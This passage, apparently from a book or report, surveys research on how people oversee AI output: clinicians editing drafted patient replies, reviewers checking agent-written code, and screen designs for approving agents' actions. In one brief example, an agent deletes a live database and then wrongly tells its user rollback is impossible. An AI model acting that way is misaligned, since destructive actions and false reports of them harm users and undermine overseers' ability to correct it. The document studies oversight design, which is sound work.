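
The Dartmouth study shows how much of the editing of drafts can be unrelated to errors. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft*, collected 146,000 exchanges between patients and clinicians at a rural American health system. They set aside 144,000 to train models and drew test messages from the rest. A clinician had answered each test message without a draft. A language model compared that answer with a draft reply to the same message and counted what the clinician would have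 had to delete and add.

Seegmiller and colleagues score a draft by combining the share of it that the clinician could keep with the share of the clinician's own reply that it already contained. The score is the harmonic mean of the two, an average that stays close to the lower number. For the best commercial setup, which used Gemini 2.5 Pro, the shares averaged 20% and 43%, and the score was 0.26. The researchers interpret this as about 26% less editing.

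Three clinicians then answered the same 40 messages, and each one's reply was treated as a draft for the others. The score was 0.24. A doctor would apparently rewrite a colleague's reply about as heavily as the best model's, presumably because clinicians want to say different things, not because the colleague was mostly wrong. By this measure, even a faultless draft would seem to need heavy editing.

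The number 146,000 can also be misleading. The hospital did not use these models for live messages, no doctor edited a draft, and nobody measured doctors' time. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) nevertheless presents the work as a study of a portal that uses AI to draft doctors' replies.

Counting the errors that clinicians catch is harder, because someone must first know which drafts contained errors. In a study by Chen and colleagues, included in Hu's review, cancer specialists judged that about 7% of GPT-4's draft replies to invented patients posed a risk of severe harm or death. The logs from New York record which drafts people used, and the pilots by Garcia, Tai-Seale and Afshar measured time, length, editing and opinions. None of these measures would show whether a clinician had left in a dangerous sentence.

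*Ambient AI in primary care* surveyed 141 British general practitioners about AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the medical note. 44% said they found errors in 10% to 30% of their notes, and 41% said they corrected nearly all their notes. If most doctors find errors in fewer than a third of their notes, many of the corrections must address something other than errors. About half considered the errors minor or insignificant. However, the survey could not capture the errors doctors missed, which matter most for oversight.

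### What a clinician can add

Clinicians have the most to add when they know, or can find out, something the model was never given. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) retells an example from the Dartmouth study in which a 32-year-old woman who takes medication for acid reflux writes that she keeps feeling sick. The model's draft suggested changing her diet, while her doctor asked whether she might be pregnant.

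The models seldom asked such questions. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies and about medication in 30%, while models without special training did so in 2% and 5%. Instead, 89% of the models' drafts offered a medical assessment and 82% a treatment plan, compared with 34% and 19% of the clinicians' replies. Many of the clinicians were paid to write ideal answers with a list of desirable content in front of them, so busy doctors may ask less often. Training on such content raised the rates at which the models asked about symptoms and medication to 29% and 20%, which suggests that much of the problem comes from how the models are set up.

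Ordinary editing is a poor way to notice a missing question. The advice about diet may have been sound, and a doctor who checked the draft sentence by sentence could have found nothing wrong. She has to think about the patient as well as the text. One precaution would be for her to read the patient's message and decide what she most needs to know before she opens the draft. This takes seconds, whereas writing her own reply first would make the draft pointless.

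A physical examination gives a doctor the same kind of advantage. She can feel whether an abdomen is tender, see that a patient is short of breath, or remember that he tends to play down his pain. A model that works from the record has this information only if someone writes it down. Sánchez treats doctors' greater skill at drawing out a patient's circumstances and wishes as a hypothesis, since none of the studies in his review directly compared doctors and machines on this skill. Most of the experiments could not have made that comparison. GPT-4's 92% came from written cases in which someone had already examined the patient, asked the questions and selected the relevant findings. In the Spanish simulation, the assistant had only the information that the doctor's questions had brought out.

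Checking is also more useful when it takes much less work than doing the whole task. A radiologist can look again at a marked area in a few seconds. Sánchez argues that checking a proposed diagnosis in a complicated case takes much the same reasoning as reaching one, and suggests that this is one reason AI has helped more with images than with open-ended diagnosis. No trial has tested this explanation. Seegmiller and colleagues propose that software could remind clinicians of the kinds of content a good reply might need, such as a question about symptoms, and leave the writing to them. Clinicians would then have no finished text to approve, but they would have to write every reply.

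## Reviewing code written by models

Code is one of the easier kinds of model output to oversee because developers can run a program before anyone depends on it. Developers also have an established routine for checking each other's work, code review, which they now apply to the work of agents.

### How a change reaches the shared code

Suppose the kettle shop cuts its return window from 60 days to 30, and a coding agent updates the refund page. The agent works on a separate copy of the code. When it finishes, the agent or the developer who assigned the task opens a pull request to add the change to the shared version. The reviewer sees a description of the change and a diff, which shows the line allowing refunds for 60 days replaced by one allowing them for 30.

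The project's tests then run automatically. A test is a small program that runs part of the code and compares the result with the expected one, for instance by checking that the page refuses an order 31 days old. The reviewer can comment on particular lines, request changes or approve. After approval, somebody merges the pull request, which adds the change to the shared code.

Reviewers look for bugs, but most of the changes that result from review don't affect what the code does. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis by Beller and colleagues in which only about 15% did. Most of the others involved things like structure and documentation, which make code easier to change later. Many developers also learn through review what their colleagues have changed.

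### Reviewing without an author to ask

A reviewer who is puzzled by a line of code can usually ask the colleague who wrote it why it is there. When a model wrote the code, the person who opened the pull request may not know. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports a summer 2026 survey of 2,590 developers at a large multinational software company and interviews that summer with 24 others, most of them heavy reviewers. In the survey, 24% said that authors could not explain or justify a change at least half the time. This happened more often than before AI tools according to 49%, and less often according to 26%. One interviewee said that authors answer, "AI just did this and I left it like that."

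Reviewers used to read a change less closely if its author had a good record, but they can no longer tell how much of it the author has checked. One interviewee now reviews everyone's code as closely as they would an intern's.

The survey was less negative than the interviews. It found no clear change in how often reviewers lacked the reasoning they needed, and more respondents said authors had become better at addressing comments than said they had become worse. Only 9% of the invited developers took part, and each comparison with the past is based on roughly 240 to 320 answers.

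A change can be correct and still be hard to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries. It uses the term "reviewability debt" for the work left to reviewers when a change arrives without a rationale, adequate checks or an owner. Respondents wanted AI-written changes to come with a limited scope, evidence beyond passing the automatic tests, and a person who would answer questions and maintain the code after it was merged. They did not reject such changes on principle.

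The prompt can partly make up for the missing author. In the experiment by Khojah and colleagues, 14 of 32 reviewers used the prompt shown above a piece of code, either as a requirement to check the code against or as an explanation of what it did. But a prompt contains only what somebody asked for, so the reviewer still has to work out why the agent solved the problem the way it did. The reviewer can ask the agent, but its explanation may be wrong.

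### What tests can replace

Tests can check thousands of cases in minutes. If a bad change still gets through, developers can usually restore the earlier version of the code.

Suppose agents propose 40 changes a day, four of them wrong, and the tests catch three of the four. The reviewer then has 37 changes to read, only one of which contains an error. Because the tests have removed most of the errors, she is searching for a rare target, which people do badly. The remaining error is also one that the tests did not reveal.

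Code written by a model can pass every test and still violate a requirement that nobody wrote down. Suppose a store cuts its return period from 60 days to 30, but customers who bought a kettle before the change were promised 60. If the agent doesn't know about that promise, its code will apply the 30-day limit to everyone. A reviewer who remembers the promise can catch the mistake, but the diff won't mention it.

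Tests can also be weak, especially when the agent writes them along with the code. If the agent wrongly counts the 30 days from the order instead of the delivery, its tests will probably repeat the mistake. Even good tests may not cover the behaviour that a change breaks. One of Newman and colleagues' interviewees described an AI-written change that fixed the reported problem but damaged the way nearly everyone viewed their mail. The team realised this only after merging the change.

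Security flaws are hard to test for because they involve things a program should not do. For example, a customer may be able to see a stranger's order by changing the order number in the page's address. A test that checks whether she can see her own order will still pass, so somebody has to think of trying another number.

Reverting a change restores the code, but it doesn't recover refunds that the faulty page has already paid or files that the agent has deleted. Carefully reading the finished code doesn't protect against actions the agent takes while working, and Wu and colleagues found that many careful code reviewers approve those actions without much scrutiny.

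### What reviewers do in practice

*On Autopilot?* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) used pull request records from public GitHub projects to compare changes that people wrote with AI, changes that people wrote without it, and changes that agents submitted from their own accounts. All came from the same projects and period. The table covers merged changes and separates established contributors, the top half by the amount of existing code they had written, from people with no earlier code in the project. It leaves out a small group in between.

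| Who opened the change | Merged changes | No comment or review from another person | Comments per change | Average time to merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established contributor with AI | 4,953 | 61% | 0.68 | 1.03 days |
| Newcomer with AI | 13,618 | 87% | 0.18 | 0.18 days |
| Established contributor without AI | 54,261 | 15% | 2.58 | 2.32 days |
| Newcomer without AI | 80,396 | 23% | 2.99 | 3.68 days |
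| Agent's own account | 4,751 | 2% | 3.25 | 2.42 days |

Of the merged changes that people wrote with AI, 79% had no recorded feedback from anyone else, compared with 20% of those written without it. The average time to merge was about 10 hours with AI and three days without. Newcomers' work normally gets the most attention, but it got the least when they used AI.

Gao and colleagues suggest that people may use AI for the easier jobs, which need less review. The last row of the table suggests that the gap may also partly reflect where the checking takes place. When an agent opens a pull request from its own account, the developer who assigned the task counts as another person, so her comments appear as feedback. When she opens it from her own account, she may have read every line beforehand without leaving any record.

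Differences between projects matter too. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 agent-written changes. But in projects with both agent-written and human-written changes, people took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agents' changes and 30.8% of the human ones. These shares are low partly because the study counts an approval without a comment as no review. The content of the comments differed more. Instructions to an agent, such as an order to fix a failing test, made up 26% of human comments on agents' changes, compared with 1.6% on human changes. Counting comments can therefore overstate how thorough a review was.

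A fast merge is stronger evidence of cursory review when it leaves no time to read the code. *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* (2025) found that agents' changes to make programs faster were merged in a median of 0.03 hours, or less than two minutes, compared with 2.65 hours for people's. Yet projects accepted a smaller share of the agents' changes (57% against 65%), so they were not approving everything. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) also found that agents' changes were merged faster on average, although changes from four of the five agents it studied drew more comments than people's did.

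None of these records show how closely anyone read the code. Khojah and colleagues measured this more directly by tracking the eyes of 32 practitioners as they reviewed four short Python files. People had written all the code, but some passages were labelled as generated by a language model. Some participants saw a given passage with the label, and others saw it without. The label made participants spend more time looking at the code, about five seconds more (33%) on one six-line passage and 15 seconds more (60%) on a 25-line passage. Many said they had reviewed the labelled code more thoroughly. Reading line by line would have shortened the jumps their eyes made, but the jumps were no shorter with the label.

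The files contained deliberate faults, but the researchers did not measure how many each person found. The extra time may have helped, since an earlier study they cite found that people who looked longer at faulty code found more bugs. The reviewers also knew that researchers were watching, and each had up to ten minutes for a file of about 77 lines, which is generous for a busy team.

Reviewers may become less attentive with practice. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of agents' changes over seven months. Between the first and last tenths of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same period, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general. The size of the agents' changes stayed about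 the same.

The study interprets this pattern as habituation. But the agents received updates during those months, and nobody measured whether their code improved. Better code would also earn more approvals and fewer comments. In the study, approval followed a reviewer's experience more closely than the date, but the two are hard to separate because everyone gains experience over time.

### What happens after the merge

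If reviewers let more mistakes through, more code should later need to be repaired or reverted. The evidence so far is mixed. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026) followed code in 182 projects and found that agents' contributions needed more corrective maintenance than human ones and introduced more security weaknesses. The maintenance burden from agents' code was larger in projects that merged more code without review. This fits with review preventing defects, but projects that skip review may also be careless in other ways.

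Other measures show little difference. *Will It Survive?* (2026) cites a finding that agents' lines disappeared at 1.11 times the rate of human lines, a gap that could be due to chance. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) describes research in which developers changed AI-generated files mostly to extend them and human-written files mostly to fix bugs, which is hard to reconcile with AI-generated code needing more repair. In the same research, people did about 83% of the maintenance on the AI-generated files. The studies that paper compares followed code for three days to a year, and some counted lines while others counted whole changes.

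A merge is weak evidence of quality. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) ran an automatic code checker on 1,210 merged bug fixes written by agents and found that the fixes had introduced new problems, some severe. Some agents seemed to cause more problems than others, but mostly because their changes were larger.

### Ten hours of reading a day

Suppose the shop's agents propose 40 changes a day and each takes 15 minutes to read. Reading them all takes 10 hours a day, or 50 hours in a five-day week. The median respondent in Newman and colleagues' survey spends six to ten hours a week on review, so the shop would need five to eight such reviewers. If it has only one, who reviews for two hours a day, she reads eight changes daily and the queue grows by 32. After five days, 160 changes are waiting, which would take 40 hours to read. The queue will keep growing until the shop adds reviewers, slows the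 agents or requires less reading. She could clear all 40 changes in her two hours only by spending no more than three minutes on each.

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software firm told its engineers to use AI to double the number of changes they merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses 196,212 changes by 802 developers at the firm from January 2024 to April 2026. The number of changes grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times.

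| Share of changes with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Because the total number of changes tripled, these shares imply that the number with a commented human review rose by only about two-thirds, while the number with no human review rose roughly ninefold.

Waiting times followed the same pattern. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of changes with a commented human review took more than about 63 hours from the first saved work to the merge or rejection. That figure peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. For all changes, it peaked at 66 hours and then fell because more of them bypassed commented review. After adjustment for size, changes that the company labelled as AI-written also took about 20% longer to get from the first human review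 to a decision than other changes by the same author in the same month, in contrast to the quick merging in public projects.

Quality did not obviously collapse under the thinner review. Reversals did not become a larger share of changes, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is the best evidence here for relying less on human readers. But He and colleagues warn that such measures miss outages, hidden defects and code that will be hard to maintain. Reversals per developer also rose, though more slowly than the number of changes. The company was unusually keen on AI and did not limit spending on it, so other firms may see a smaller surge.

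### Reducing what people have to read

Smaller changes are easier to understand, and 47% of Newman and colleagues' respondents said that changes were too large at least half the time. But splitting up the work doesn't reduce the total. If the agents propose 80 changes that each take seven and a half minutes to review, the reviewer still has 10 hours of reading, and she may lose sight of how the changes fit together. The main benefit is that errors are easier to find when each change has fewer lines.

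Developers can keep an agent's misreading of a requirement out of the tests by writing them before the agent writes the code. The shop's developer, for example, could test the deadline with an order delivered 29 days ago but placed 33 days ago. Writing tests first works only for requirements she has thought of, and it takes some of the time the agent was supposed to save. None of the studies above measured how many errors it prevents.

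In the survey, 27% of developers put having the author check the change first, by hand or with an AI tool, among their two most helpful measures. This was the most common choice among measures that did not specifically concern AI reviewers, just ahead of giving reviewers more context on the author's intent (26%). If ten developers each direct agents that produce four of the 40 changes, each has an hour of reading a day, which is manageable. However, these developers' checks are not independent, because a developer who gave the agent a mistaken instruction will probably accept code that follows it. The ranking also reflects opinions, since the survey did not measure defects.

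AI review is already routine at the company, where 82% of respondents had used it. Most of those asked said it had made their reviews better (78%) and faster (68%). Yet people who used it reported slightly more difficulty keeping up with the volume, perhaps because overloaded reviewers are more likely to use it. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (2026) likewise found that projects that relied more on AI-assisted review were not necessarily quicker. Someone also has to check the AI's comments, which 35% of respondents said were inaccurate at least half the time.

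Of the respondents, 54% said that the AI reviewer's comments failed to cover all the important issues at least half the time. This figure reflects their impressions. Measuring how many bugs the tools catch would require testing them on changes with known bugs, and He and colleagues note that researchers have only begun to evaluate these tools. *The End of Code Review* (2026) nevertheless argues that human review is no longer worthwhile, because agents read every file and leave fewer and fewer defects for people to find. This depends on how many serious defects people still catch after an agent's review, and better agents could well bring that number close to zero. But the paper also describes agents' reviews as deterministic, which language models generally are not. Adding more agents also has limits, since some developers who ran several found that they sometimes flagged the same issues.

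Most reviewers already focus on what matters most. In the survey, 71% said their reviews had shifted toward larger questions such as design and intent, and 57% said they had become more selective about what they examined within a change. Suppose eight of the shop's 40 daily changes affect payments or customer data. Spending half an hour on each of those takes four hours, and spending 15 minutes on each of four changes picked at random from the other 32 takes one more. This halves the total reading time, doubles the time spent on the riskiest code, and uses the random sample to provide some evidence about the code nobody reads.

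It is hard to know which changes are critical. A small edit to how the program handles dates may be far from the refund page and still change every customer's deadline, so the shop has to sort changes by what depends on them as well as by where they are. Reviewers need to know the code well to do this, and many learned it by reading their colleagues' changes. One of Newman and colleagues' interviewees called review "my main mechanism for understanding what's happening in the product", and so hesitated to let an agent take it over.

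## What the screen can show to make checking easier

Developers who can't read every change can check more of them if each check takes less time, and the same is true of clerks and doctors. How long a check takes depends partly on what the screen shows.

### What a check costs

Checking an agent's work saves time only if checking it and redoing the wrong parts takes less time than doing all the work by hand. Suppose the kettle shop's clerk needs five minutes to settle a complaint herself, and the agent's proposals are right 90% of the time. If she checks every proposal and redoes the wrong ones, the redoing takes an average of half a minute per complaint, so a check must take less than four and a half minutes to save time. With an agent that is right 60% of the time, the limit is three minutes. In general, a check must take less than a × t, where a is the agent's accuracy and t is the time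 the task takes by hand.

In his June 2025 talk *Software Is Changing (Again)*, Andrej Karpathy, who spent about five years working on Tesla's self-driving software, said that the AI generates and people verify, so users gain by making that cycle as fast as possible. He suggested showing the work visually, because people take in images more easily than text. He also suggested working in smaller pieces, because a 1,000-line change arrives instantly but he still has to make sure it contains no bugs. *Andrej Karpathy on Software 3.0*, a summary by Wang (2025), lists making verification "easy, fast to win" as the first piece of advice.

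A screen can speed up checking by making errors easier to see or merely by satisfying the reader sooner, so speed alone is a poor goal. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve joint decisions when they make the AI's answer easy enough to verify. If an AI claims that a maze has a way out and draws the path, a person can follow the line much faster than she could solve the maze. But if the path runs through a wall, the maze may still have another way out, so a drawn path can confirm that a way out exists but not that there is none.

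### Highlighted differences

A diff marks changes in red and green, so a code reviewer doesn't have to compare two versions by eye. Karpathy likes being able to accept or reject a diff with one keystroke, and wonders what one would look like in a program such as Photoshop. In the shop, the screen could highlight where a draft reply differs from the standard one, or where a refund differs from the price the customer paid.

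*HoT* (2025) tested a related kind of highlighting, which marks facts in a question and the places where the model's answer uses them. People checked 240 answers to arithmetic and reading questions, half of them with highlights. They spent about 47 seconds on a highlighted answer, nearly 25% less than on the others. This average combines right and wrong answers, so it doesn't show that people caught more errors. *HoT* also cites a 2019 study by Ramírez and colleagues in which good highlights saved time but poor ones made people less accurate. If the model chooses what to highlight, it may not mark a fact it overlooked. Ordinary code is a safer way to choose highlights when it can find the discrepancy itself, for example by comparing a refund with the price paid.

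### Links to the supporting passage

A source link lets the reviewer compare a statement with the document behind it. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested links and explanations with 308 people. Each person answered eight difficult factual questions after seeing a model's answer to each, which was wrong half the time. The model's answer appeared alone, with an explanation, with three links, or with both an explanation and links.

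| What people saw | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| All three | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Links were the only addition that made people noticeably more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. Adding an explanation to the links undid most of their benefit on wrong answers. People agreed with wrong answers so often partly because the researchers chose questions that most people got wrong unaided.

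Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link. When the model was wrong, people who opened at least one link gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who were offered links but opened none. This difference may arise because careful people open more links, although the links led to mostly accurate pages. Some participants also found an answer more credible just because it had links.

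The screen could instead show the relevant passage. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) had people check generated answers using the full source document, passages that a search program retrieved from it, or a model's explanation. Passages and explanations both saved time compared with the full document, but explanations made people worse at detecting wrong answers. Passages were a good compromise for simple checks, but the full document may still give better accuracy for complicated ones, presumably because the retrieved passages can omit the decisive sentence.

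More detailed links don't necessarily change what people do. Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026), in *PaperTrail*, built a screen that matches each claim in a model's answer to evidence in scientific papers and marks unsupported claims and omissions. The 26 researchers who tried it trusted the model less than they did with ordinary citations, but didn't edit its text more heavily. The researchers were working under time pressure, and some found the screen cluttered. The amount of editing is also a rough measure, since correcting one number can matter more than rewriting a paragraph.

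Interfaces often reduce clutter by showing an overview first and details on request. *VArify* (2026), a tool for checking a model's statements about food science, works this way. For example, a user who doubts a relationship between two substances can open the excerpts it is based on. The *VArify* paper does not settle whether this reduces the work of checking or only moves it elsewhere.

### Consequences and whether the user can undo them

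The screen can state an action's consequence in plain words, such as "Pay $45 to Dana Reyes's card". A command such as "issue_refund" identifies what the program will run, but not who will be paid or how much. The screen can also show whether the shop can take the payment back, how, and until when.

Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission prompts show whether and how the user can undo an action, with stronger warnings when the user can't. They did not test such a prompt, but their survey gives a reason to keep this information brief, since 42.1% of respondents sometimes skipped or only partly read an agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information.

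Any on-screen statement about whether an action can be undone should come from the program's own records, because the model can be wrong about this. UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a lecture on approving agents' actions, discusses the Replit agent that deleted a live database. The agent told its user that rollback was impossible, but restoring the data worked.

The lecture matches the amount of oversight to the consequences of the action. An agent can read files and edit its own copy of a project automatically. It should notify people when it creates something shared but reversible, such as a draft pull request. Sending an email or publishing a grade requires approval of that exact action, and deleting data requires two people or an emergency procedure with extra logging.

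### Marks of uncertainty

The screen can show uncertainty as a percentage beside an answer or a flag on a doubtful field. Calibrated percentages match the model's accuracy on average, but the reviewer also needs them to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. A model that is right 66% of the time and always displays "66%" is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the reviewer choose which answers to reject.

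*Beyond Accuracy* (Li and Steyvers, 2025) tested this second property on its own. In the study, 110 people watched dots in four colours move for three seconds and said which colour was most common. They then saw an AI's answer and its confidence, and could change their own answer. Four groups had an AI that was right 66% of the time, but how well its confidence separated right from wrong answers differed between groups. A fifth group had a less accurate AI with excellent separation. The study measured separation as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 means the confidence is useless and 1 means it separates them perfectly.

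| AI accuracy | Separation | People before advice | People after advice | With ideal use of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% | 66% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% | 71% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% | 75% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% | 82% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 78% |

Better separation of the AI's right answers from its wrong ones raised joint accuracy from 67% to 78%, although the AI was no more accurate. An AI with 55% accuracy helped people as much as the best of the others, and more than the three with 66% accuracy and poorer separation. Separation helps because it shows people which answers to decide themselves. If an AI is right on 66 of 100 questions and reliably marks its errors, a person can accept those 66 answers and get about half of the other 34 right on her own.

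The last column applies Li and Steyvers' formula to each group's starting accuracy. The formula assumes that a person has the same chance of being right on every question and always follows whichever answer is more likely to be right, their own or the AI's. People came within about four points of this ideal, but they had the advantage of seeing the right answer after each of 100 trials, so they could learn how reliable the AI's confidence was. The shop's clerk rarely finds out whether a refund was right and so has less chance to learn this.

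Displayed probabilities were less useful in two experiments reported in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026). On visual puzzles, people who saw the model's probability for each option were right 60.5% of the time, more than any other group, but the differences between groups with AI help could be due to chance. On logic questions from a law school entrance test, people who saw the probabilities scored 47.0%, and people who saw only the model's answer scored 48.5%.

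The program may be able to use the probabilities better than the reader can. A simple rule that takes the AI's answer when its top two probabilities are far apart, and otherwise keeps the person's, would have scored 69.5% on the puzzles. Cohen and colleagues calculated this afterwards from existing answers, so the rule still needs a fresh test. The result suggests using a good confidence signal to decide which cases the clerk sees, instead of asking her to interpret the signal in each one.

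### What explanations do

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (April 2026) reports an experiment comparing explanation formats. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI image, and asked for a free-text diagnosis. One randomly chosen group worked without advice. The other three saw GPT-4's output as a single diagnosis, as a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or as a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

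| Format of advice | Model's own accuracy | Gain over no advice, in points (95% interval) | Radiologists who followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25% to 31% |
| Ranked list | 65% | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

The figures for the ranked list refer to its first diagnosis, and the ranges in the last column depend on whether the accompanying explanation was correct.

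Step-by-step reasoning produced the largest gain, 7.2 points more than a single diagnosis and 9.7 more than the list. Spitzer and colleagues believe the reasoning helped radiologists recognise the model's mistakes. That fits the comparison with the list, but radiologists who saw only a single diagnosis rejected wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw the reasoning.

Part of the gain may come from better advice, because asking the model to reason also made its answers more accurate. Spitzer and colleagues separately analysed the cases where the model was equally right or wrong in all three formats. In those cases, radiologists scored 94.0% with reasoning and 95.8% with the list, and reasoning had no significant advantage. That comparison leaves out the cases where the model's correctness depended on the format, and a regression that adjusted for the correctness of the advice still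 favoured reasoning. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the format as a whole helps than that reading the reasoning exposes errors. The model alone also outperformed every group of radiologists.

Kim and colleagues' explanations, by contrast, raised agreement with wrong answers. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) found a similar pattern when people could not easily check the answer. In the study, 125 high school graduates saw answers to university entrance problems in science and mathematics, and half of the answers were wrong. An explanation arguing for the answer raised acceptance of right answers from 60.4% to 74.0%, but also of wrong ones from 54.2% to 58.0%. The model's full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers to 75.0% and left acceptance of wrong ones almost unchanged, at 54.0%.

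People shown arguments both for and against the answer accepted the fewest wrong answers, at 46.9%, and accepted 67.7% of right ones. Each group had only 25 people, so a gap of seven points on wrong answers could easily be due to chance. If the measured rates are accurate, two-sided arguments beat one-sided ones only when the model is wrong more than about 36% of the time, because they also make people reject more right answers. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), the model was right 75% of the time, and arguments for both answers helped people when it was wrong but gave no overall advantage.

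Explanations can help a great deal when readers can check them. In Cohen and colleagues' study of logic questions, a model's explanations raised people's accuracy from 48.5% to 72.5%, above the model's own 60%. With explanations, people corrected 47.5% of the model's errors, compared with 27.5% when they saw only its answer. On visual puzzles, people who saw explanations corrected only 16.2% of errors. In a separate study of such puzzles, explanations raised people's confidence but not their accuracy. Explanations probably help less with visual puzzles because readers have to translate the words back into shapes, whereas they can compare each step of a verbal argument with the text of the question.

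Contradictions in an explanation can also help people notice that an answer is wrong. One wrong answer in Kim and colleagues' study was that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the explanation included population figures that showed otherwise. People agreed with 69.7% of wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, and with 83.3% of those whose explanations were consistent. A program that removes contradictions from an explanation may therefore remove one of the few clues readers have that the answer is wrong.

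### A judgment before the model's answer

The screen can hide the model's answer until the reviewer has entered her own. This should reduce automation bias, but it may also make her ignore good advice. In Cohen and colleagues' separate puzzle study, 27 people answered before seeing the answers of an AI that was usually right about 76% of the time. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to only 49.8%. For each extra point of initial confidence on a five-point scale, the odds that they adopted a conflicting answer were about 42% lower. Because everyone answered first, the study can't show how much of this reluctance to switch came from the order.

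Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions made doctors more accurate when shown before the doctors had formed a first hypothesis, but hardly helped afterwards. Asking for a judgment before showing the suggestion therefore suits reviewers who do well on their own. To save time, the clerk could first answer only one small question, such as whether the customer wants money or a new lid. She would still have to read the message to answer it.

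### Approving the exact action

A careful approval doesn't help if the program then does something else. A language model may write a different reply if the program runs it again after the clerk approves the first one. A customer may send another message while a refund waits in the queue, or a colleague may already have paid the refund. The UT Austin lecture therefore ties each approval to "one exact effect" rather than to a goal such as "sort out the kettle complaint".

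The agent first prepares a complete record of the action without carrying it out. For a refund, the record contains the order, the amount, the card, the text of the reply and the conditions that must hold, such as no earlier refund. The program computes a digest of this record, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character. It stores the clerk's approval with the digest, her identity, an expiry time and a random number that it will accept only once.

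Just before paying, the program computes the digest again and checks that the approval is still valid and unused. It also looks up the conditions again, because the order's status can change while the record stays the same. If anything differs, the approval lapses and the clerk sees a new request. The lecture sets the expiry at 15 minutes and warns against treating an approver's absence as consent. After the payment, the program saves a receipt with the payment service's own reference number, so nobody has to rely on the agent's account of what it did.

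The record must include everything that affects the outcome, so if the action runs a script, the digest must cover the script file too. But if the record includes irrelevant details, such as the time of the last page view, a change in those details will void the approval and prompt the clerk again unnecessarily. The digest covers only what the program does, so the screen must show the clerk the same recipient, amount and text that the digest protects.

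### Rebuilding one prompt

Suppose the shop's current prompt is "Run issue_refund(order=20817, amount=45)?" with the options "Yes", "Yes, and don't ask again" and "No". The customer has written, "The lid is cracked. Please just send a new one." The clerk can't see this message, and the command looks like every other refund. The table shows a better prompt.

| Change | New prompt | Reason |
|---|---|---|
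| Ask one question first | "What does the customer want: money, a new lid or something else?" | The clerk reads the message before the proposal can influence her |
| Show the source | The customer's sentence and her photograph, copied by ordinary code | Evidence on the screen needs no click, and the model cannot misquote it |
| State the consequence | "Pay $45 to Dana Reyes's card" | The clerk approves an outcome instead of a command |
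| Mark the difference | "Customer wants: new lid. Proposal: refund" in a contrasting colour | The mismatch is the one thing she needs to notice |
| State reversibility | "You can cancel until 3:40 pm", taken from the payment service | She knows how much a mistake would cost |
| Flag a specific doubt | "No replacement lid offered yet" | She can act on a missing step more easily than on "82% sure" |
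| Leave out the argument for paying | No explanation unless she opens it | One-sided explanations can make wrong answers more convincing |
| Separate the refusals | "Try another solution" and "Stop work on this case" | The agent learns whether she rejects the payment or the whole approach |
| Remove "don't ask again" | A manager sets standing rules on another screen | A tired click cannot become a permanent permission |
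| Bind the approval | "Valid for 15 minutes for this payment and reply only" | Any change to the order, amount, card or text requires a new approval |

This prompt lets the clerk see, without opening the order, that a refund is the wrong remedy. But it is longer than the old prompt, and for a routine $45 refund the opening question may take more time than it is worth. The shop could ask that question only for larger refunds and a random sample of small ones.

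### Tests that are still missing

In the experiments on links, explanations and confidence, people judged answers, not actions that an agent was about to take. Most of the experiments also used older models, such as GPT-4 and DeepSeek R1. Researchers have yet to run controlled tests of highlighted differences, statements of reversibility or a required first judgment with current agents. Binding is easier to test because it needs no participants. An engineer can change one field after an approval and check whether the program blocks the action.

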